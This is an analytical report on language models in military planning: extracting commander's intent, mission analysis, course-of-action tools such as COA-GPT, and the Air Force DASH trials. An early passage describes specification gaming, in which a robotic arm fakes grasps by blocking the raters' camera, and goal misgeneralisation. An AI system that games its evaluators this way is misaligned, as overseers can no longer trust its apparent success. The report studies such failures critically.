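A wrong measure can do harm even when the order is complete. If the system treats more civilian cars passing a checkpoint as a good result, it will give a high score to a week when everyone flees. The staff can do similar harm by measuring the right things but weighting them badly, for example by misjudging how many tonnes of supplies a lost truck is worth.

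A language model's trained defaults are another source of error, and are harder to correct. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) measured how far users can move them. Park gave versions of GPT, Claude and Llama twenty business decisions with two options each, then changed the context, for instance by adding a crisis, to see whether their recommendations changed. For Llama, Park could compare the model before and after its developer trained it toward values such as safety and honesty. That training made it substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when the new context gave a legitimate reason to. The commercial models were at least comparably rigid. In a separate task, where the model ranked the interests of different groups, the training shifted Llama's priorities instead of making it neutral.

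Park also calculates that moving a model to an even split takes about three times as large a shift, on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, if it starts out choosing one option 99% of the time instead of 90%. Park concludes that better prompting cannot overcome such strong defaults. However, the scenarios came from management, and the evidence on commercial models is indirect because their makers don't release the untrained versions. A default can also help. If planners forgot the families, a model with a strong tendency to protect civilians might put them back into the plan, though the headquarters could lose this benefit when it switches models.

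Specification gaming is one of two terms researchers use for how a system ends up pursuing the wrong thing. The system finds a way to score well that its designers did not intend. CNAS describes a robotic arm that was trained to grasp objects using ratings from people watching through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The raters were rewarding the appearance of success, and a second camera would have shown that the arm was not holding the object.

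Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the score is right. CNAS gives the example of an agent trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right, because "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score during training. Similarly, a planning system trained on exercises in which the fastest plan was always best for civilians could learn to optimise for speed alone. Its designers might not find out until an operation in which the fastest plan was worse for civilians.

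Better technology may not fix either fault. CNAS points out that a more capable system with the wrong objective may pursue that objective more effectively.

### How people fill the gaps, and whether a model can

A brigade commander who reads "keep the road open" has had years of the same training as the person who wrote it. Both know what the Army usually means by "secure", and the brigade commander can ask about anything that is unclear. But people still misread intent more often than doctrine implies.

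Shattuck, in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, tested this in four US Army battalions. Each battalion commander wrote an order, and four company commanders wrote their own orders from it and briefed them back. Researchers then gave the commanders at both levels two reports of events the plan had not covered. In one, the company could not complete its task but could still serve the battalion's purpose, and in the other, it had finished easily and had to decide what to do next.

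The battalion commanders judged that their subordinates' decisions matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases. Shattuck found that three of these matches were coincidences and three were actually different decisions, which left 11, or 34%. Company commanders who had served longer under the same battalion commander did no better. Those who succeeded referred to the intent statement, while those who failed generally did not. Some pairs of officers disagreed about what doctrinal terms such as "delay" meant. The study was small and tactical, so the percentages may not carry over to a theatre headquarters, but they are a reason not to compare AI with a perfect subordinate.

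Language models can probably interpret a commander's purpose better than older software could. An optimiser cannot use the sentence "keep the people in their homes" until somebody turns it into numbers. A language model can infer directly from the sentence that families need fuel, open schools and a road they feel safe driving on. It can also explain in plain words how it has interpreted the order, so the commander can correct any mistakes.

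Unlike someone who has worked with the commander, the model won't know that the commander got angry about the last evacuation unless someone wrote it down. It can ask questions, but its designers have to make sure that it asks instead of guessing, which is presumably why the spacecraft planner's instructions tell the model to leave gaps. Even if the model summarizes the intent well, its plan may not follow it. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) compares the principles of mission command across several countries with what machines can do, and answers "Yes and No" for commander's intent.

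Shattuck's method would test this more directly. A headquarters could give a commander and a model the same unexpected reports, record their answers separately, and count the matches. Testing human subordinates the same way would provide a fair baseline for the model.

### When the mission and the campaign conflict

Sometimes a commander's intent is clear but its objectives cannot all be achieved. British researchers studied commanders in simulated conflicts where the immediate mission worked against the wider campaign. *Devolving Command under Conflicting Military Objectives* (Smith, Dodd and Moffat, 2008) presents a mathematical model of how commanders choose, based on those observations, and *Regulating Autonomous Agents facing Conflicting Objectives* (Smith and Dodd, 2011) develops it further.

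Experienced commanders mostly behaved as if they were weighing outcomes by their probability and value. The exception was when no option served both the mission and the campaign, but one did well by ignoring the campaign and another by ignoring the mission. Some commanders then became hypervigilant or suppressed the decision. Even perfectly rational commanders would be unpredictable in this situation, because one officer could choose a full attack while another with similar training and information chose a retreat.

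The model gives each plan the value

*U = k₁ × (tactical success) + k₂ × (strategic success)*

where the two weights add up to one. Smith and Dodd apply it to a battle group that must evacuate civilians from two districts of a city and clear two others, all within a fixed time. The commander has to decide how much of the time to allow for each job. If the expected delays fit within the total, a compromise is best. If they don't, an even split can become the worst choice in its neighbourhood.

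An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each job has a 90% chance of success with all the spare time, a 70% chance with half of it, and no chance with none. Splitting the time gives two 70% chances, which is better than one 90% chance. But if longer delays reduce the chances to 60% with all the time and 20% with half, the commander does better by giving all the time to one job and abandoning the other. When the jobs have nearly equal weights, a tiny change in either weight decides which one is abandoned.

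Software that uses this formula will make the same jump without any sign that the decision was difficult. A commander who sees only its recommendation won't know that a weight of 0.49 instead of 0.51 would have reversed it. Smith and Dodd put much of the responsibility on the higher headquarters, which can avoid such dilemmas by allowing enough time for both aims.

Adding up weighted scores can also rule out a compromise that the commander would prefer. Suppose one plan scores 10 for the mission and 0 for the campaign, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on each. If the weights sum to 1, the third always totals 4, while the better of the other two totals at least 5, so no weights will select the third. A commander might still want it because it partly serves both aims. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* acknowledges this weakness of weighted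 sums and points to non-linear methods that avoid it. For instance, judging each plan by its lower score would select the third.

### Formal languages for intent

Military engineers were working on machine-readable orders long before language models. Sudnikovich and Pullen complained that the commander's intent, the most critical information in a command network, was usually sent as free text, which was too ambiguous for automated decision aids. Their answer was Battle Management Language, a standard vocabulary for orders that sorts military terms under who, what, when, where and why. *Developing a Coalition Battle Management Language to facilitate Interoperability* describes the aim as a "digitized commander's intent".

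Hieb and Schade (2007) saw that a language for orders has to be unambiguous enough for software and expressive enough for a commander's goals. The coast-road task fits the format easily, and "to enable civilian supply" could go under "why". But a subordinate would not learn from that entry that the province must be able to feed itself, which is the reason to consider fishing boats.

Reece and Ruth (2019) describe a successor standard called C2SIM, which connects command systems with simulations, and TNO, a Dutch research organisation, lists a 2020 edition with an extension for land operations. These standards help different programs exchange the same order, but they can't supply a purpose that its author left out.

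*NormCode* (2025), a general-purpose language for AI plans, tries to combine free text with strict formats. An author writes the plan in near-natural language, software adds the detail a machine needs, and a reviewer reads a plain version before anything runs. Its designers say this introduces no ambiguity. But the software can still resolve an existing ambiguity wrongly, because it has to choose one meaning when it turns a word like "open" into a precise condition. The plain version would at least let the commander see which meaning it chose.

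### In the Moment

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has tried to learn priorities from people's decisions. Its In the Moment programme began with medical triage, where experts often disagree and no answer is clearly right. DARPA (2022) planned to move from small-unit triage to mass casualties. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the second phase, which started in April 2025, moved into cybersecurity and the problem of conflicting priorities instead.

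*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced test scenarios in which each answer reflects a high or low level of some attribute, such as fairness or risk aversion. In one case from *ALIGN* (2025), an unadjusted model chose to treat a thief first because the thief had the most serious injuries, but a medic who gives weight to what patients deserve might choose someone else. In Kitware's system, the language model only rates every option on each attribute. A simple calculation then picks the option closest to the profile of the person the system is meant to match.

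McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They used profiles of four attributes, including how far people favour their own unit and how much they value their personal safety. AI adjusted to a profile matched it significantly better than unadjusted AI on all four attributes. When participants had to choose which of the two to delegate to, they picked the adjusted AI 85% of the time. Trust rose with similarity, but the correlation was only about 0.22. British medics went through similar trials in October 2025 and learned only afterwards that the decisions they had judged came from an AI, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*.

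These results are more encouraging than Park's because they show that instructions can shift a model's priorities, at least among options that someone has already written. But a profile falls short of a commander's intent because it describes how a person tends to decide, not the purpose of a particular operation. A cautious commander may want a bold plan at Marren. People may also prefer to delegate to an AI that shares their mistakes.

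### SYNTHComm and systems that ask

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University want to build the commander's intent into the software from the start. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, they argue that human approval at the end comes too late, because by then algorithms have positioned forces and ranked targets. Their proposal, SYNTHComm, translates intent into constraints and weights that apply to every automated decision.

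Annett and Giordano picture a system's behaviour as a spectrum, like sound. Slow-changing components hold lasting things such as the commander's intent, and fast ones hold reactions to local events. A weighting function preserves the slow components and strengthens or weakens the fast ones according to risk and circumstances. Annett and Giordano offer no test results, and the analogy has a weakness, because a quick local decision to close the coast road for a day could defeat the whole purpose, while the intent may have to change overnight. Somebody also has to choose the weights, so SYNTHComm moves the problem of getting *V* right to an earlier stage without solving it.

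Another approach is to keep the system uncertain about *U*. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, mentions cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to serve a person's goal without fully knowing it. The machine learns about the goal from what the person does and, because it is uncertain, has a reason to ask questions.

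Suppose the system gives equal odds to two readings of the Marren order. On the first, the road must stay open all day, and on the second, a few hours every night are enough. An all-day plan is worth 80 to the commander on the first reading and 60 on the second. A night-only plan is worth 30 on the first and 90 on the second. Without asking, the system should choose the all-day plan, which has an average value of 70. If it asks first and then picks the right plan, the average is 85, so asking is worthwhile as long as the delay lowers the plan's value by less than 15 points. If the system is already 95% sure of the first reading, asking adds only 1.5 points, so it will probably go ahead without asking, even if that reading is wrong.

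The system also has to ask the right person. LaCroix notes that a system can serve one person's goals well and still fail others with a legitimate claim on it. The task force commander may be content with night traffic while the theatre commander, whose intent the operation must also serve, is not. If both of the system's interpretations of the intent are about opening hours, it will never ask whether families would be too afraid to use the road.

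## Mission analysis: drawing tasks, limits and assumptions from higher orders

A planning system gets most of its information from the higher headquarters' order. The order and its annexes can run to hundreds of pages, and the staff has to find every task, limit and deadline in them, often within hours. Language models are good at this kind of reading and sorting. But the staff builds the rest of the plan largely from the resulting lists, so anything left out of them may never make it into the plan.

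### From a long order to short lists

The software first converts the order into plain text, which can lose maps, overlays and scanned pages. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so if the order is too long, the software either summarises it in parts or searches it for passages that seem relevant to each question. The model then follows instructions such as "list every specified task with its deadline" and writes the list one item at a time. Unless the designers add a separate check, the software doesn't track whether the model has covered every sentence of the order.

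Some items need more interpretation than others. The model can copy a specified task almost word for word. It may have to calculate a deadline if the order gives it as a number of days after the first landing. It has to infer an implied task, such as clearing the mines when the order is to reopen a mined harbour. Assumptions, such as permission to fly over a neighbouring state, are harder still because they concern what the order leaves out.

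Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a system that two students built at the US Army Command and General Staff College, the Army's school for majors. They used four agents on a Palantir platform:

- The first read all the scenario documents, the commander's guidance and Army doctrine, then listed tasks, constraints, facts, assumptions and risks.
- The second read only the main order, the intelligence annex and the relevant doctrine, and analysed the terrain and the enemy.
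- The third combined their results into a timeline, a mission statement and proposed criteria for judging courses of action.
- The fourth turned all this into a briefing, without access to the original order.

Fourteen other students did the same analysis by hand in about five hours, while the pair with the agents took two, including an hour of setup. The article rates the AI briefing as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. A score of 100% meant an exact match, so the scale measures resemblance more than quality. The article judges the AI's mission statement clearer than the students', but an improvement could lower the score as much as a mistake. The experiment was run only once, the article names no independent raters, and the agents used models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which is now old.

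The AI briefing lacked some elements, such as risk assessments, which the article attributes to gaps in the agents' instructions. A better model might have left out the same elements. An instructor would probably notice a missing risk section, but one limit missing from a long list is much harder to spot.

### How "keep the port usable" disappears

Suppose the main body of the theatre commander's order reads, "Reopen the port of Marren before the first snow." The civil affairs annex, on page 143, includes the instruction, "Keep the port usable. Do no damage to cranes, quays or the channel that would take more than three days to repair." The province has enough fuel for thirty days and gets most of its supply by sea.

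The model's summary reads, "Task: seize and reopen the port of Marren before the first snow." It has merged two similar sentences, one about reopening the port and one about keeping it usable, and dropped the second requirement. An order to reopen the port would let the task force wreck the cranes while capturing it and rebuild them afterwards, but an order to keep it usable would not. The summary is incomplete but says nothing false, so an officer who checks it against the main body of the order will find nothing wrong.

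| Product of mission analysis | With the limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Capture the port intact | Capture the port |
| Assumption to check | The enemy has not prepared the cranes for demolition | Engineers can rebuild the port before winter |
| Criteria for comparing plans | Speed, losses, damage to the port | Speed, losses |
| Question for the commander | How much delay is acceptable to save the cranes? | None |

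The error in the last row may do the most harm. The commander would have had to choose between a quick assault and a working port, and now nobody will raise the choice. The higher commander stated this requirement clearly, unlike the earlier omissions, in which the staff forgets to tell the software something.

The limit is more likely to be lost when it passes through a chain of agents. Suppose, for illustration, that an order contains 40 limits and each of three successive summaries keeps any given limit 95% of the time. About 34 limits will reach the briefing (40 × 0.95³). At 99%, about 39 will, so even a reliable model can lose something from a long order. An agent can restore a missing limit by rereading the order, but the staff college's fourth agent had no way to do this.

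An AI agent made a similar mistake in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of tax tasks. A homeowner asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a large tax break, but it left out that she would stop satisfying the requirement around the end of August 2027. She needs that deadline only if the sale is delayed, just as the task force needs the limit on damage most when the assault on the port goes badly.

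### A brigade's account from Fort Polk

Three staff officers of the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade described how they used AI in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. During a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, the brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. This followed the Army's rule that a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available planning time and leave the rest to its subordinates. The officers say most brigades are significantly slower under the same pressure, but they give no figures for other brigades or for their own without AI. A brigade also works well below the operational level and coordinates far fewer forces than a theatre headquarters.

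They found AI most useful for five jobs. When the division's order arrived, one tool extracted tasks, limits, command relationships and deadlines, and the staff sent its battalions a warning order within an hour. A second tool drafted the mission analysis for officers to refine. AI also turned a spoken plan into a written order, and later drafted the timelines and tables that staffs otherwise spend hours keeping consistent. The executive officer also used it to write awkward questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

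The lead plans officer gave the spoken plan at a map, talking through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Thirty minutes later, the staff had a first draft of the order in the Army's format. The officers argue that a commander's intent often gets lost as people write down, interpret and reformat what was said, and that this method reduces the loss. This is plausible, partly because anyone can check the order against a transcript. But the plans officer did most of the talking, so the order would also have preserved anything that officer had misunderstood about the commander's wishes.

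The brigade's officers developed the courses of action by hand, and the brigade did not let AI set the intent, choose the decisive operation, accept risk, authorise fires or sign orders. These restrictions protect the commander's decisions, but they apply after mission analysis. If an AI-drafted list had omitted a limit from higher orders and nobody had noticed, the officers could have developed courses of action that did not account for it.

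The tools made errors, any of which could have led to a missed link-up or to units firing on their own side. They produced wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (lines on a map that coordinate movement) and plausible control measures that were not in the original order. Some travel times were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The officers call the problem "hidden confidence", because the text was polished and gave no sign of doubt. Section chiefs caught these errors, but the article doesn't give their number, so it is little help in estimating how many a tired staff would miss.

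All the examples are errors in something the AI wrote. An officer can catch an invented control measure by searching for it in the division's order. The officers list no omissions, either because the tools made none or because omissions are harder to see. They say the extraction was less error-prone than scanning the order by hand, but they publish no error count.

### Tracing each line

A table that links every planning statement to its source line would catch both kinds of error. Engineers use the same method to check that a design meets its requirements. For Marren, part of it might look like this:

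| Source line | Exact words of the order | Planning statement |
|---|---|---|
| Main order, line 212 | "Reopen the port of Marren before the first snow." | Task 1: seize and reopen the port before the first snow |
| Main order, line 240 | "Do not strike the dam." | Limit 1: no strikes on the dam |
| Civil affairs annex, line 87 | "Keep the port usable." | *Blank* |
| *Blank* | *Blank* | Halt at Phase Line Heron |
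| Inferred from main order, line 212 | "Reopen the port of Marren…" | Task 2: clear mines from the harbour channel |

A blank on the right means the analysis has dropped something, while a statement with nothing to its left is either an assumption or an invention, like Phase Line Heron. Implied tasks have no line of their own, so the table shows the line each was inferred from.

The staff has to build the table from the order as well as from the plan. If they only look up a source for each planning statement, they will find Phase Line Heron but miss the port, because the summary contains no statement about keeping the port usable. Ordinary software can number every sentence of the order before the language model reads it, so that the left-hand column is complete even if the model would have left some sentences out.

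Somebody then has to check the blanks. A long order will have thousands, most of them next to sentences that require nothing. Searching for words such as "must" and "no later than" would shorten the job but miss "The province has fuel for thirty days," which explains why the port matters. The table also needs the exact words, because a hurried officer might match "keep the port usable" with Task 1 and move on. The table can show that a sentence is missing, but people still have to judge whether a planning statement means the same as its source.

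Some existing tools do part of this. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes an exercise in which a staff college student group with no intelligence officer used Claude to judge which of five courses of action the enemy was following. The students told Claude to cite its sources and to stop and ask when information was missing, ambiguous or contradictory. After 40 new pieces of information, it rated one course 60–65% likely. The students thought it gave too little weight to the enemy's bridging equipment on another route, but they let it continue with its own assessment as a standing contrary view. Noll and McConnell don't report which side was right, and no group did the exercise without Claude. This was an intelligence exercise, but the students' two instructions to Claude would also be useful in mission analysis.

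Citations help people check what a model has written, but they don't reveal what it left out of its sources. A planning tool for cyber teams from the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, a joint programme of the US Air Force and MIT, has a similar gap. It drafts plans from the operators' documents and lets them accept or reject each proposed change, but this review won't show them a requirement that the draft omitted.

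### The 36% claim

The best-known figure for AI in mission analysis is the 36% time saving that Scale AI uses to promote its work on Thunderforge. The fullest public account, in *Media Monitor*, adds that the teams tested produced work at least as good as that of control groups. It attributes the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization" and doesn't say how many teams took part, what they analysed or how quality was measured. It also doesn't say outright that the teams used Thunderforge. Outsiders can't check the result because only the vendor's promotion and summaries of it are public.

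The claim is also broader in the advertising. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, the sign-up page for the company's e-book, offers to "compress strategic and operational planning time by 36%". If mission analysis takes a quarter of total planning time, cutting that quarter by 36% shortens the whole process by 9%.

Scale AI has been more careful elsewhere. In a June 2026 brief on wargaming, it complained of "too little comparative evidence" and called for every major wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with and without agents. A month later, its *The Agentic Coalition* (2026) told NATO readers that the near-term advantage lay in wargaming and simulation, not in faster staff work. The company may have received the 36% result after that, and a test with control groups could be better evidence than the brigade's account. But the test's value for the commander's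 intent depends on the missing quality measure. If the raters scored clarity and correct format, the Marren summary could have done very well despite omitting the limit on damage to the port.

NATO's trial of Onebrief, a web-based planning tool, on unclassified scenarios provides less evidence about speed. According to the NATO Innovation Hub, the tool covered planners' needs in one place, and they liked how quickly its developers responded to feedback. The public summary also stresses the need for tools that work across several languages and in degraded conditions. It contains no figures for speed or accuracy and doesn't specify how much AI the planners used. A shared planning tool could still help at Marren, because everyone would see the missing limit once one officer restored it, though until then they would all be working from the same incomplete list.

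### Tidy documents without AI

Human staffs can also produce neat analyses of an intent that nobody has thought through. Sookermany and Slensvik (2026), in *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, call this the checklist effect. They teach at the Norwegian Defence Command and Staff College, where they have watched student teams follow the standard procedure and quickly settle on similar plans. The intent may stay vague but look settled because the documents agree with one another. In several exercises, teams that spent longer on the problem reached very different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve. These are teachers' observations, not a controlled experiment, but they suggest that AI is not the only cause of tidy plans with a vague purpose.

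AI could make mission analysis better or worse. The officers at Fort Polk say it gave them more time to understand the problem and picture the fight, which is close to what Sookermany and Slensvik recommend. But Sookermany and Slensvik expect AI to amplify whatever way of thinking a headquarters already has, so a staff that mostly fills in templates may only fill them in faster. The Small Wars Journal article accepts that orderly AI text could hide conflicts over priorities that a human staff would have argued about, but also credits the AI agents with exposing hidden assumptions. None of these accounts measures how a staff spent the time it saved, or whether it asked the commander better questions.

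The number of readers matters too. In the staff college experiment, two people with agents did work that otherwise took fourteen, so far fewer people had a reason to open the annexes. At Marren, one of the missing readers might have been an engineer who knew how long it takes to replace a harbour crane. But the three hours saved would be more than enough for someone to read the whole civil affairs annex.

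## Developing courses of action

The staff now turns its lists of tasks, limits and assumptions into candidate plans. A tired staff may have time for only two or three, while a language model can draft dozens. Published tests of AI at this step mostly measure how fast it produces plans and whether the plans would work, so a plan for Marren could do well on both and still drive the people out of the province.

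### How COA-GPT turned an order into a plan

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), two researchers at the US Army's research laboratory, built an early system of this kind, called COA-GPT. They used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model that is now several generations old, to plan a battle in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The battle took place in a version of the strategy game StarCraft II modified so that its units behaved like tanks, infantry and helicopters.

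The system worked in five steps:

1. A standing prompt told the model to act as a commander's assistant. It included short extracts from doctrine and the commands available, chiefly to move to a point and fight anything on the way, or to engage a particular enemy unit.
2. Another prompt gave the mission, the coordinates of the four bridges, and the type and position of every unit on both sides. Some versions also received a map image.
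3. The model returned a plan with a name, a short description of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit.
4. Software drew the plan on a map. A person typed corrections, and the model rewrote the plan.
5. Once the person approved the plan, software translated the commands for the game and ran the battle.

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers wrote two corrections beforehand and used them for every plan. One had both friendly aviation units attack the enemy's aviation. The other sent only the scout to one of the bridges and split most of the remaining force into two groups to attack the enemy artillery. In the example they show, the model made both changes.

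Goecks and Waytowich describe this as following the commander's intent, but both corrections were orders to particular units, and the mission prompt didn't include the reason the objective mattered. The test shows that a commander can fix a plan with a sentence of plain English, which would be useful at Marren if a draft didn't account for the families. It doesn't show that the model can use a statement of purpose to work out what a commander would want.

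Each method earned 10 points for every unit that crossed a bridge and every enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for every friendly unit lost or sent back across. With text input and no corrections, COA-GPT scored higher on average than reinforcement learning programs, which had learned the scenario by trial and error. The best of those programs had needed 112,000 simulated battles, while COA-GPT wrote a plan in seconds. Corrections made its scores higher and more consistent. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert.

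The 3.4% gap is small, given that the expert steered the units throughout the battle while COA-GPT's units kept to their opening commands. But the corrections had given the model some of a person's tactical ideas. With or without corrections, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, and the human expert lost the fewest. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT's losses were higher because it could not adjust once the fighting began.

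The score only partly reflects those losses. If two plans get the same number of units across, one that destroys twelve enemy units and loses eight scores the same as one that destroys six and loses two, though most commanders would care which they got. The published scoring rules also give no points for taking the objective, which was the purpose of the mission.

### What came after it

Companies soon offered similar functions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Defense Llama as a tool for generating courses of action. Scale AI adapted it from Meta's language model for military users in November 2024. But secrecy has kept public evaluations of complete systems scarce, as Park, Shim and Kim (2026) point out in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, so research prototypes are easier to judge.

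*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits the planning among several agents. One looks for routes that fit the commander's intent and avoid threats, another estimates each route's success, losses and duration, and a third coordinates the bombers and fighters. A rule checker then sends impossible plans back for repair. In a simulated air attack, these plans succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 49% for plans that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote alone. The commander's intent influences the choice of routes but is not part of the final score, which rewards destroying the main target and subtracts for losses, ammunition used and departures from the planned path.

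*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes an Army prototype that trains software to plan for a squad of about ten soldiers. Its first mission is "attack to destroy", chosen because it is simple and easy to measure, according to Corbett. The software earns 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and loses 5 if its own squad dies, with smaller amounts for each soldier. That is a reasonable place to start, but "keep the people in their homes" would be much harder to score.

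### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared AI tools with human planners in a series of two-week events in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each 2025 sprint covered one decision from a framework that, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), divides command and control into 52 decisions. Programmers from several companies and one Air Force team built tools for that decision. The human planners were battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

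| Sprint | Decision | People without AI | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible, allowed and desirable against something on the battlefield | Baseline | Decisions seven times as fast; three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Which weapons to use against a target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | How to combine and time the supporting aircraft, jamming and other help | About 19 minutes; 48% of options viable | Under a minute; 97% viable for the best system |

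The DASH-1 figures come from the Air Force's own account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The battle managers first worked through a scenario without AI, then through similar ones with the new tools. Because everyone used the tools second, practice may explain part of the sevenfold gain, but probably not all of it. The AI's error rate was about the same as the people's.

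The size of the speed-up in DASH-2 depends on how it is measured. In time alone, eight seconds is 120 times as fast as 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) also accounted for the larger number of options and put the speed-up at about 400 times. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the sprints, told DefenseScoop it was 16 times, which must come from a different measure.

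Some of the AI's options had subtle faults. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gave the example that a tool might choose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He said people would have to keep checking the options for the foreseeable future. The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), rated the software's accuracy as on par with people's. The two accounts can both be true, since people make mistakes too. About 70% of one company's options were valid, and a single correction to its software would have raised that above 90%.

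In DASH-3, American, Canadian and British operators built longer sequences of actions. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the organisers watched for invented facts in the AI's output and found none. One operator described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for a real planning staff.

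In May 2026 the Air Force joined the separate steps by passing problems through three tools in turn, which chose an action, matched weapons to it and built the supporting plan. A captain reported completing five or six tasks in the time one had taken by hand. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying the analysis was still under way.

### What "viable" meant

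The Air Force evaluated the DASH-3 options itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Neither that report nor Henley's defines "viable and tactically valid", identifies the judges or mentions whether they knew which options came from a machine. Ohlund said the AI considered risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, so a viable option was probably one the available forces could carry out using sound tactics.

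The contest also favoured the machines. The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems and put them under heavy pressure, with an hour to find solutions. One operator was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company with the best tool had first cleaned up the briefing's spreadsheets and translated its text into a form the software could use. A human team with a well-organised briefing might have scored higher than 48%.

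The 97% is also the best system's score, while the 48% describes the people in general. Suppose seven equally good systems each produce 30 options, and each option has an 85% chance of being valid. The highest of the seven scores will average about 93% through luck alone. Luck of that size can't explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but it is a reason to expect the best system to score below 97% next time.

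DASH-3 is fairly good evidence that AI can quickly produce workable answers to an unfamiliar tactical problem, at least when somebody has prepared the data. It does not show whether those answers were what a commander wanted.

### Scoring fidelity to intent

The published results from COA-GPT, IFPV and the DASH sprints do not include a score for fidelity to the commander's intent. The DASH-3 briefing included the intent, and the DASH-2 tools could rank their options by it, but there is no published measure of how well those rankings matched what a commander meant.

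The DASH-3 result could reverse if options were also judged on whether they served the commander's intent. Of the human planners' options, 48% were viable, compared with 97% of the best AI's. If all the humans' viable options served the intent, the AI would need at least 49.5% of its viable options to do so to match the humans (48 ÷ 97). The AI may well have done much better than that, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

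The closest thing to a test of AI at this step covers the previous one, mission analysis. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Scale AI staff, gave language models ten fictional crises and asked for a mission analysis of each. Military planners wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for grading the analyses, such as whether an analysis deals with the tension between protecting civilians now and a possible later order to change the regime. The best model passed 62% of the items. Across the main group of sixteen models, the pass rate was 66% on items about the higher headquarters' mission and intent, but only 33% on items that required judgments no document stated. About six in ten failures were omissions.

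The operation was based on the idea that protecting civilians would weaken the enemy regime, but an analysis by Claude Opus 5 lost that purpose. It listed the regime's weaknesses and, in a separate section, called for releasing evidence of the regime's killings, but it never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime.

MA-Bench has no human baseline and grades the analysis that comes before the plans, but its method would suit a test of the plans themselves. For Marren, the commander would write the intent and then privately answer questions about events the order doesn't cover, as in Shattuck's experiment. Other officers would turn those answers into items such as "families can use the coast road in daylight". They would also list mistakes to penalise, such as wrecking the cranes. All of this has to happen before anyone sees a plan, or the plans will influence what the commander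 claims to have meant.

A staff alone, an AI alone and a staff with AI would then plan from the same cleaned-up data. Judges would score viability and fidelity separately, without knowing who wrote each plan. The test would need several judges because experts disagree. Four planners who graded the same MA-Bench items had an agreement score of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

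The testers should also change the intent while leaving the forces and terrain alone. If the plans stay the same, the system is not using the intent. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault of this kind in its own benchmark. The software stored the setting for how a scenario was framed but didn't use it, so changing the frame did not change the plans. Someone who didn't know about the fault could have mistaken this for consistency.

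Finally, the commander should read the plans and record any change of mind. A plan that breaks one of the original items may have missed the intent, or it may have shown the commander a better way to achieve the purpose. Counting both as failures would unfairly penalize AI and good staff officers.

### From air battles to campaigns

DASH used "course of action" in a narrow sense. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* defines the task as adding whatever support a chosen weapon needs to produce a chosen effect. Someone has already decided what to do and most of what to do it with, which are the questions that courses of action have to answer in a campaign.

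Many of the DASH results should still carry over to campaign planning. A campaign plan contains thousands of details about fuel, distances, loads and timings, and a tool that handles them for an air strike can probably learn to handle them for a convoy. With fewer impossible plans, the staff would have more time to discuss the campaign's purpose.

Feedback is much slower in a campaign. The DASH-2 programmers tried their tools in 45-minute simulations, often with battle managers sitting beside them, and corrected faults within days. At Marren, the staff will not know for months whether families are staying, and it can't rerun the winter with a different plan. A simulation can shorten the wait, but only by assuming how families behave, which is part of what the staff needs to find out.

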